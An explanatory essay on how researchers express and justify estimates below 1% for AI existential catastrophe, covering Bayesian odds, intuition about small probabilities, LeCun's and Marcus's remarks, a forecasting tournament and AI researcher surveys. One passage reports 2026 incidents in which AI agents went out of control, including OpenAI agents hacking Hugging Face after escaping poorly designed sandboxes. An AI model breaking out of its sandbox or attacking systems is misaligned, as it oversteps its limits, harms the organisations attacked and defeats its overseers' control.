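# Estimates below 1% in the AI risk debate: how researchers state and defend them, and what they justify

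## What it means to put a probability below 1% on an AI outcome

People who build and study AI disagree about whether it could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Many of them state their view as a probability, informally called p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists estimates from 0% to 99.9% and notes that there is no standard method for making them. A related disagreement is whether and when there will be transformative AI, which is roughly AI that changes the economy or society as much as the industrial revolution did.

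Some people put the probability of one of these outcomes below 1%, and a few put it below one in a million. Here, "sceptic" is a neutral term for someone whose probability for the AI outcome under discussion is below 1%. To judge whether a sceptic's number is reasonable, it helps to know what kind of probability it is and which outcome it refers to.

### Credences, odds and evidence

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects credences to betting. Someone whose credence in a claim is 0.8 should be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. If their credence is 0.001, or 0.1%, they should be willing to pay up to ten cents. This comparison gives some sense of what 0.1% means, but it is imperfect, because a person who hates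 gambling may refuse a bet they expect to win, and nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction.

A prior is a credence held before a person takes a given piece of evidence or argument into account, and a posterior is the credence afterwards. The calculation that leads from one to the other is easiest in odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule then reads:

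posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) works through an example that starts below 1%. About 2.4 million of the roughly 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year, so the prior credence that a randomly chosen member of this group died is 0.87%, or odds of about 1 to 114. Learning that the person was at least 75 years old raises that credence. Some 57% of those who died were that old, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of roughly 1 to 11, a posterior of 8.2%. If old age had been equally common in both groups, the ratio would have been 1 and the credence would not have changed.

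### Why differences at the low end are easy to miss

Below 1%, percentages become hard to read, and other notations help.

| Percentage | "1 in N" | Odds | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 10⁻² |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 10⁻³ |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.00002% | 1 in 5,000,000 | 1 to 4,999,999 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

On a chart running from 0% to 100%, all four probabilities in the table would fall in the first hundredth of the axis, and the bottom three would look like zero, even though the first is 50,000 times the last.

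Whether to compare small probabilities by subtraction or by division depends on what the comparison is for. By subtraction, going from 1% to 0.01% is a drop of 0.99 percentage points, while going from 0.01% to 0.0001% (one in a million) is a drop of only 0.0099 points. By division, each step cuts the probability by a factor of 100. Division is the better comparison for questions about evidence, because Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, and reversing either step takes a ratio of about 100. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* makes the same point with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so that equal factors become equal distances. Measured by the ratio of the odds, the gap between 1% and 0.01% is about as large as the gap between 50% and 99%, which most people would consider a substantial disagreement.

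People seem to have poor intuition for differences between very small probabilities. A statistics textbook from Macmillan warns that 15 per million and 15,000 per million are both too small for intuition to tell apart, though the first is 0.0015% and the second 1.5%, on opposite sides of the 1% line that defines a sceptic here. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) gave 519 online participants a few thousand points each, worth some tens of cents, and asked them to choose between two gambles. For one group, the riskier gamble carried a very small chance of losing everything and the other carried none. For the second group, the safer gamble also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of total loss, and the riskier one a chance fifteen times as high. Expected value favoured the same choices in both groups. The first group leaned slightly towards the gamble with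 no chance of total loss, while the second clearly preferred the riskier gamble with the higher gains, as if the two small risks were about the same.

Perfors and Van Dam conclude that people do not round such probabilities to zero but may not register a fifteen-fold difference between them. The first group's lean was barely significant for a single choice but much clearer when participants picked a policy for 2,000 rounds. The stakes were small and the participants were not forecasters, so we can't assume that AI researchers make exactly this mistake. But Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) reported a similar result in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*. Laypeople judging the safety of chemical plants from accident probabilities needed fairly rich context, such as comparisons with other risks, to tell low probabilities apart.

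Insensitivity to differences between small probabilities can make people overreact or underreact to a risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein worry about overreaction. When an outcome is dreadful, people may put almost the same value on removing the risk even if its probability is 20 or more times higher. The same insensitivity would let someone dismiss a 1% risk as confidently as if it were one in a million.

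### Why zero is a different kind of answer

A probability of 0% does not belong on the same scale as the estimates in the table. Each row can be reached by dividing the one above it, but no amount of dividing gives zero. A person who starts at 0% and follows Bayes's rule will stay there whatever they observe, because odds of zero multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still zero. Someone who starts at one in five million needs very strong evidence to change their mind, but such evidence could exist.

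The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice that probabilities of 0 and 1 should be kept for statements that are logically false or true. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they were mistaken. Lindley used the example of the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Its probability could be as low as one in a million, he wrote, but it had to be above zero, because someone who assigned it zero would remain unconvinced even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

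Philosophers call a close relative of the rule Regularity, and not all of them accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an argument on each side. In favour, Kemeny and Shimony showed in 1955 that anyone who violates Regularity is open to a set of bets on which they cannot gain and might lose. The argument against it uses a coin of unknown bias. Someone who spreads their credence evenly over every possible bias between 0 and 1 must give zero credence to the bias being exactly 0.5, because a single point on a continuous line has no width. This person does not seem incoherent. The example is a good objection to Regularity as a universal law, but it does little to justify a probability of zero for AI catastrophe, which covers a great many possible futures rather than a single point.

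A published "0%" may be a rounded figure, or a way of saying that the speaker thinks the idea is silly. The speaker probably doesn't mean to promise to ignore all future evidence, but a literal 0% would require that, which makes it a much stronger claim than 0.00002%.

### The outcome, the date and the conditions

A probability also has to refer to a defined event, which people in the AI debate often leave unspecified. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Grey and Segerie add that many experts give no timeframe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires a catastrophe probability to come with a defined event, a deployment context, a time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind it.

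Three kinds of claim are especially easy to confuse: that transformative AI will arrive by some date, that AI will cause a catastrophe by some date, and the conditional claim that AI will cause a catastrophe if transformative AI arrives.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to transformative AI by the end of 2100, a 1% chance to an existential catastrophe from AI if transformative AI arrives, and a 0.1% chance to such a catastrophe by the end of 2030. These estimates are consistent if she gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, expects any catastrophe to follow soon after its arrival, and neglects the chance of a catastrophe without it, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The same views imply a 0.9% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2100. A journalist could accurately describe her as someone who gives transformative AI a 90% chance or as someone who gives an AI catastrophe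 a 0.1% chance. If a sceptic about catastrophe is anyone whose estimate is below 1%, she counts as one when asked about the period to 2100, but narrowly fails to when asked about the risk given transformative AI.

People with opposite views of the technology can also give similarly low probabilities of catastrophe by a given date. One person might think transformative AI has only a 1% chance of arriving by 2050, but that humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving it. Another might give a 90% chance to its arrival and a 0.5% chance to catastrophe if it does arrive. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe are 0.5% and 0.45%. If transformative AI arrived tomorrow and neither learned anything else, the first person's estimate would rise to 50%, and the second person's only to 0.5%. Their cruxes (the questions whose answers would change their probabilities) are different, so an argument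 that should worry one of them might be irrelevant to the other.

Experts' estimates would be more useful if they gave probabilities for the components as well as the total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the overall probability into four components. It states that no expert estimates of these components were known, so it uses illustrative values chosen to match published totals.

The severity of an outcome has to be specified as carefully as its timing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe from the probability that such a catastrophe turns out to be existential. Someone who puts the first probability at 5% and thinks humanity would recover nine times out of ten is left with a 0.5% chance of an existential outcome by that route. Their total would also have to include any chance that humanity permanently loses meaningful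 control through gradual institutional change, without such a catastrophe.

Assumptions about how people will respond are harder to spot. An estimate may be based on the assumption that companies and governments will keep working on safety and step in when something goes wrong, or on the assumption that they won't. The same person could consistently give a low estimate under the first assumption and a high one under the second. The low estimate would then depend partly on other people continuing to take the risk seriously.

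### Two meanings of "prior"

A sceptic who says "my prior on this is very low" could mean at least two things. They may mean the credence they had, or think one should have, before hearing the arguments about AI in particular. Or they may mean their current estimate, after weighing those arguments. People in the debate switch between the two senses, but more often mean the second.

Skillful Reasoning's *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* describes prior and posterior credences as relative to a particular piece of evidence, so one number can be a posterior with respect to last year's arguments and a prior with respect to next year's news. Bayesians disagree about which starting priors are acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes subjective Bayesians, who permit any coherent prior, from objective Bayesians, who also want priors to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading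 credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. On the subjective view, a starting prior of either one in a million or 90% for AI catastrophe is permissible.

Most published figures are estimates that people have thought through. Grey and Segerie describe a p(doom) as a person's subjective assessment of things like AI development timelines, how hard alignment is (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), and how capable governance will be. The arguments about AI risk concern these same subjects, so a p(doom) already reflects some view of them. Such estimates are not necessarily very precise, though. Axios quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

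Two people can both say 0.1% and have reached it from opposite directions. One may have started near one in a million and found the arguments strong enough to multiply the odds by a thousand. The other may have started at 10% and found good reasons to lower it. Telling either of them to "update on the arguments" means asking them to count the same arguments twice, unless they have missed one or misjudged its strength. A sceptic can also double count, by lowering their estimate because they find the case for AI risk weak and then citing the low estimate as a reason to distrust that case.

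## How researchers express very low probabilities

Researchers who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely often say so without giving a percentage. They may call the idea ridiculous, compare it to another remote danger, say that other problems matter more, or decline to estimate its probability. These responses mean different things, and several don't show whether the speaker's probability is above or below 1%.

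Many of the examples below come from Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who has since founded AMI Labs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, a top prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Journalists have recorded him expressing much the same view in several of these ways, so his statements are a good test of how much the wording matters.

### Numbers and upper bounds

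Lists of p(doom) values often give LeCun's as below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. This is an upper bound, so it could mean 1 in 20,000 or 1 in a billion.

A bound also needs an outcome and a deadline so that it can be compared with other estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave both on 9 September 2026, when he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put this at more than 10% within the next decade. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), reproduces the post. Anybody who gave less than 0.01% for the same outcome over the same decade would disagree with Hubinger by a factor of more than 1,000.

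It is also unclear whether LeCun gave the figure himself. The *List of p(doom) values* published by PauseAI, a group campaigning for a pause in AI development, describes his view as "less likely than an asteroid", and none of his remarks quoted below includes a percentage. If someone converted that comparison into 0.01%, the figure looks much more exact than anything he said.

At the other extreme, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios. If LeCun did put it at 0.01%, their odds would differ by a factor of about 100 million.

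### Zero, and statements that sound like zero

The word "zero" in a headline may not refer to a probability. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports from an interview that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. But the article uses "zero concerns" to describe his attitude to recent incidents in which AI agents went out of control, including the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes (the closed environments in which developers test agents) and called the incidents "totally preventable".

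Neither remark amounts to a probability of zero. Many people don't worry about flying even though they know that planes crash. LeCun's lack of concern may also depend on engineers doing their jobs well.

Strong language is just as hard to convert into a probability. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked LeCun in 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he replied "that's complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. He evidently thinks it very unlikely, but people say this sort of thing whether they would put the probability at 0.5% or one in a million. Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun* nevertheless lists his p(doom) as "~0%", citing an interview from October 2024. Copying that entry into a table beside other people's 10% and 20% would wrongly suggest that they all answered the same question.

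LeCun's longer explanations are more informative than his one-liners. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used large language models to break down what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises and conclusions. In the models' summary of one episode, LeCun concludes that sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence leading to human extinction is implausible. His premises include that human-level AI will arrive gradually, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that designers can control how AI behaves. He also expects safety to improve step by step, as it did for jet engines.

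This conclusion is about a particular kind of scenario, so someone could accept it and still worry about a slow loss of control, or about people using AI to build weapons. The models also gave each of LeCun's premises a confidence score of 75 to 90. This score is the models' confidence that the premise is present in what he said, not his own credence in it.

Flat denials can also be narrower than they sound. The title of Marcus's post denies that AI will kill all humans "by 2030". In the text he says that machines are not trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", and that they are not yet superintelligent but presumably will be eventually. He also doubts that anyone has explained how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to harm people to killing everyone. These statements support a low probability of extinction by 2030, but they don't give his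 probability for 2100, or for outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control. The phrase "is not going to" also doesn't claim certainty in ordinary English, since people say it isn't going to rain when they think there is a 5% chance of rain.

### Comparisons with asteroids and nuclear war

Comparing AI doom with another event puts an upper limit on its probability only if the reader decides what that event is and how probable it is. According to PauseAI's list, LeCun considers AI doom less likely than an asteroid. In September 2026, Axios reported him as saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

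The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago. If impacts of that size happen about once every 66 million years, the chance of one in a given century is roughly 1 in 660,000. But "an asteroid" could also mean one big enough to destroy a city, and those are far more common. "Nuclear holocaust" could likewise mean a large nuclear war or one that leaves no survivors. The table shows how much the upper limit on the probability changes. Only the first row is based on a dated event, and it relies on just one. The assumptions in the other rows are illustrative.

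| What the comparison refers to | Assumption | Ceiling per century |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs | One every 66 million years | 1 in 660,000 (0.00015%) |
| An asteroid that could destroy a city | One every 1,000 years | About 1 in 10 (10%) |
| A large nuclear war | 10% chance per century | 1 in 10 (10%) |
| Human extinction through nuclear war | 10% chance of war, 1% chance that it kills everyone | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) |

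If both of LeCun's comparisons are about human extinction, the asteroid comparison sets a ceiling of 1 in 660,000 and the nuclear war comparison a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, nearly three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher. If he meant any large nuclear war, the gap is nearly five orders of magnitude. If the asteroid only has to destroy a city, its ceiling is higher than the one for extinction through nuclear war, because on these assumptions such an impact is 100 times more likely.

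The nuclear comparison alone may not put LeCun's estimate below 1%. If he thinks a large nuclear war has a 20% chance this century, and by "a lot less likely" he means ten times less likely, his probability of AI doom could be 2%. The calculation has to use his own estimate of nuclear war, because a listener who thinks such a war is almost impossible would infer a much lower number than he intended.

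LeCun's two remarks are consistent, since someone who thinks AI doom is less likely than a dinosaur-killing asteroid would normally also think it less likely than nuclear war. The asteroid comparison is probably the older one, because PauseAI's undated entry still describes LeCun as working at Meta. The newer comparison, with nuclear war, doesn't show that he changed his mind or raised his estimate a thousandfold.

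A comparison with asteroid risk also depends on the time period. The risk of an impact is about the same every century, so the upper limit it sets for the next ten years is only a tenth of the limit for the next hundred. Most people who worry about AI, however, expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of very capable systems. If a speaker means the next decade and a listener assumes the next century, they will take different numbers from the same comparison.

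### Ranking extinction below other problems

Some critics say only that other dangers deserve more attention. Marcus told the news agency AFP in 2023 that AI's existential threats may currently be "overblown", as The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023) reported. Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* quotes a fuller passage from the interview. He describes people using AI to manipulate markets, the victims blaming the wrong country, and the conflict escalating to nuclear war, then adds, "Extinction? I don't know."

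This is compatible with a probability well above 1%. Someone could think AI disinformation in elections is nearly certain and extinction is 5% likely, and reasonably call disinformation the more pressing problem. It is also compatible with Marcus's denial three years later, because "I don't know" had no date and the denial covered only the years to 2030.

According to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun argues that the real danger is people making life-altering decisions because of exaggerated claims about AI, and he says that extinction fears are wrong. The denial shows that he thinks extinction is unlikely, and his ranking of the dangers adds very little to that.

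A ranking of problems can imply an upper bound on a critic's probability of human extinction if the critic says what the ranking is based on. Suppose a critic ranks problems by expected deaths and puts one that will kill 100,000 people above extinction, which would kill about 8 billion. The critic's probability of extinction must then be below 1 in 80,000. Few critics specify a measure like this, and many would reject expected deaths.

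In a September 2026 revision of their podcast study, Truong and colleagues count eight speakers who argued that the danger comes from human misuse of AI rather than from AI acting on its own. They place this argument on the optimistic side of the debate about existential risk. But human misuse is one of the two broad routes to catastrophe that experts worry about, so a speaker who makes this argument might still think a catastrophe quite likely.

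### Declining to give a number

Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, responded to Hubinger's estimate five days later in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026). He objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. In his view, stating a probability implies an expertise that doesn't exist. He writes that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from someone in Hubinger's position will take it for an expert estimate.

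The frequency view, a serious theory of probability, supports this kind of refusal. It defines a probability as the rate at which something happens over a long run of similar cases, and human extinction by AI has no such run. Other critics would accept an estimate without past cases if the mechanism were well enough understood. Engineers can estimate the chance that a new rocket will fail before it has flown, using tests of its parts and a model of how they work together. A critic may reasonably think that nobody has a comparable model of a superintelligent AI.

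Someone who refuses to give a probability on either ground is not implying that it is zero, because defending zero would also require the kind of evidence they say is missing.

The main reply is that a credence doesn't have to match any frequency, so people can have one about an event that has never happened. A critic can answer that a range, perhaps from one in a million to 20%, describes their state of mind better than any single figure inside it. That position seems coherent, but a person with that range can't say that the risk is below 1%.

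If the lack of past cases rules out an estimate of 10%, it also rules out 0.01% and "negligible". LeCun comes close to inconsistency when he calls any estimate a wild guess and then ranks AI doom far below nuclear war. He can rank the two risks without knowing the probability of either, but he needs some reason for the order. Hinton agrees that such estimates are wild guesses but still gives one of 10% to 20%.

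It is hard to know how common refusal is. The podcast study comes closest to counting refusals, but its method does not suit the question well. For the original version of December 2025, Truong and colleagues collected transcripts of 463 episodes. Two language models extracted the arguments independently, and a third reconciled their answers. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk in pairs to identify the earliest premise on which the two sides conflicted. That premise was a claim about causes in 37% of the 1,072 disagreeing pairs and a forecast in 27%.

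The revised version has 7,477 disagreeing pairs and similar results for these two categories, at about 40% and 26%. The smaller categories changed much more. Disagreements over definitions fell from 17% to 4%, while those over values (labeled "evaluative" in the revision) rose from 1% to 11%. The pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so they are far from independent.

The study's five categories don't include one for disagreement about whether anyone can estimate the risk. One of the models used the term "epistemological" for a dispute between the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who appeared in separate episodes. Truong and colleagues note that the dispute was about whether assigning probabilities is valid, and they moved it into the evaluative category. They did the same with a dispute between the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky over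 whether the argument for AI risk is coherent and testable. Other refusals to estimate the risk may also have been placed in the five categories. Still, the large share of causal claims and forecasts suggests that most guests who played down the risk were disputing what AI would do, and had reasons that an opponent could examine.

### What a listener can infer

Speakers and listeners may also understand the same number differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had given that figure for the next generation of aircraft. Very low numbers could mislead in the opposite direction. A researcher who says 0.01% might mean only that they don't take the idea seriously, while the audience hears something like a measured failure rate.

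| Form | What a listener can infer | What a listener can't infer |
|---|---|---|
| Number or upper bound | The size of the estimate, or its ceiling, if the speaker gives an outcome and a period | How the speaker reached it, or how far below the ceiling their own estimate lies |
| "Zero" or a flat denial | The speaker thinks the outcome very unlikely | A literal 0%, or the speaker's view of later dates and other outcomes |
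| Comparison | A ceiling, if the other event is clear and the speaker's probability for it is known | A change of mind when the speaker picks a different comparison |
| Ranking | The speaker would give other problems more attention | A probability below 1% |
| Refusal | The speaker thinks the evidence can't support a number | That the speaker thinks the risk is negligible, or that it is high |

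## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show about estimates below 1%

Surveys avoid some of the ambiguity of public remarks because everyone answers the same question with a number. They suggest that estimates below 1% are common among superforecasters (generalists selected for high accuracy on short-term questions in forecasting tournaments) but a minority view among AI researchers. However, the answers depend heavily on the outcome and deadline in the question. In one experiment with the general public, changing how the question was asked lowered the typical answer by a factor of several hundred thousand.

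### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most detailed evidence on very low estimates comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, published the first results in a peer-reviewed journal. The institute's summary counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, but it may have switched the two totals, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction.

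Participants answered 59 questions in four stages, first alone and then in teams, where they read each other's reasoning and could revise their forecasts. The institute paid for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. Because no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, it paid bonuses on long-run questions for predicting what other participants would say.

Forecasters in the tournament estimated the risk of extinction separately from the risk of catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI. The table shows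 their median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction, and those from a separate survey of the public.

| Extinction caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Public (college graduates) | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The typical superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% at every date. The typical AI expert was also far below 1% for 2030, so whether most experts count as sceptics depends on the deadline. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of 200 for 2030 and a factor of 8 for 2100. Whether the typical superforecaster counts as a sceptic depends on the outcome, because superforecasters gave a median of 2.13% to AI causing a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2100.

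The medians don't show how much the members of each group disagreed. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, while two gave estimates far below the rest.

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed 163 answers from the whole tournament and converted them into yearly risks. Converted back to the full period from 2023 to 2100, the middle 90% of the non-zero answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%, with a median of 1%. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Including those seven, roughly one participant in eleven gave an estimate below one in a million.

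Grilo supposes these forecasters meant only that the risk was astronomically low. Answers to the other questions support his reading. Ten people also gave zero to extinction through nuclear war, and five gave zero to extinction from any cause, which includes causes nobody has thought of yet. Some may have typed 0 because it was easier than counting decimal places.

People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. A low estimate for AI may therefore partly reflect a general belief that humanity is hard to kill off, rather than a judgment about AI itself.

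Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates than the rest. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. This supports low estimates only if people who are good at predicting others' answers also tend to be good at predicting the distant future, which nobody has been able to check over such long periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

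### The same people, 5% and 1 in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of events with known probabilities. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance".

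| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | The first divided by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A ticket that pays $100 if the event happens would be worth $5 at one estimate in the first row and less than a thousandth of a cent at the other. Most respondents probably didn't have a settled credence near either number, and worked one out from what they saw in the question.

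Their relative judgments changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Perhaps people had some sense of how AI compared with other dangers, but little idea of how likely any of them was.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the examples and the format, because the institute changed both at once. The examples could have had a strong effect. Both medians are lower than the probability of a newborn becoming president, so many respondents may have decided that extinction was less likely than that and picked a slightly lower number. A list of common events, such as rolling a six, might have led to much higher answers.

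The format could also matter by itself. People mostly see mid-range percentages, in weather forecasts or election polls, and 1% can feel like the smallest reasonable answer. "One in X" is familiar from lotteries, and X can be as large as one likes. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a risk as smaller when it is expressed as a percentage than as a frequency, such as 5 in every 100 people. If "1 in 1,000" sounds more alarming than "0.1%", a person who wants to convey a tiny risk will choose a larger X to make it sound as small. Some people also mistake a larger denominator for a larger risk.

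Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking two groups for percentages and two for "1 in X", and showing the examples to only one group in each pair. Until someone does this, neither side can claim that the experiment supports its view. A sceptic can argue that asking for percentages inflates estimates of AI risk, and someone who is worried can reply that the examples, which include lightning deaths, deflate them.

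### Would experts be as easy to move?

The Forecasting Research Institute did not repeat the experiment with its experts or superforecasters. An employee, commenting in a personal capacity below the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If the other format lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their median would fall from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

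The tournament's materials may also have influenced the answers. The background information on AI listed seven earlier estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. An expert without a firm view could easily have settled near 5%.

Superforecasters saw the same list, and it doesn't seem to have kept their estimates there. Their median for 2030 was 0.0001%, so the format can't have confined all of them to whole numbers. A different format might still have produced even smaller estimates.

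Surveys of AI researchers have found wording effects too. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The estimated chance reached 50% after 17 years when respondents were given probabilities and asked for dates, but after 34 years when they were given dates and asked for probabilities. This twofold difference is far smaller than the factor of 750,000, but the respondents were published researchers answering a question about their own field.

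The institute has since made small probabilities a research priority. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* describes a plan to measure how reliably forecasters handle such numbers and to look for ways of asking that reduce their errors. In September 2024, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, still said in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He thought the tournament's figures might be too high or too low. By late 2025 the institute was testing different wordings in its newer expert panel, with results to follow.

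For now, the difference between 3% and 0.38% is evidence of how two groups differ when they answer the same question, but it is much weaker evidence that either number is close to what careful people would say under every reasonable way of asking it.

### How many AI researchers are below 1%?

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

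This question had no deadline and covered more than extinction, so a researcher could consistently answer 5% here and 0.5% to the tournament's question about 2100. The wording again affected the answers. Another version asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause it, so the probability should be no higher than in the first version, but the median was 10%. Different researchers answered the two versions, so the medians don't show that any individual was inconsistent.

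In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed researchers' answers to the general question and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. At least one researcher in twenty therefore answered 0%, or something that rounds to it. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points and the median was 5%, which would fit quartiles of 1% and 20%. If those are the quartiles, no more than a quarter of researchers answered below 1%. The share below 1% was then probably between 5% and 25%, compared with more than half of the superforecasters on the narrower question about extinction by 2100.

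The research group AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the median on the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

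A doubled median shows that estimates in the middle of the field rose, but the sceptics may not have changed theirs. People who had been at 3% could have moved to 10% while everyone below 1% stayed where they were. The researchers also answered well before the AI agent incidents of summer 2026.

Surveys about policy are even less informative on this point. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.5% could agree with them, either because they consider 0.5% too high or because they worry about other harms.

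People who ask a chatbot what experts think are likely to get a misleading picture of how much expert estimates vary. Kauk put the general question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models had probably been trained on published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence for 10%, and their answers barely reflect the researchers who answered 0%.

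### Doubts about catastrophe, more than about advanced AI

Very low estimates of AI risk over long periods now seem to come much more often from doubt that advanced AI would be disastrous than from doubt that it will ever exist.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives by 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

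A few panellists could be below 1%, since a median doesn't rule that out. But the median of 80% is far from the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction in the tournament. Even in 2022, superforecasters gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI exists.

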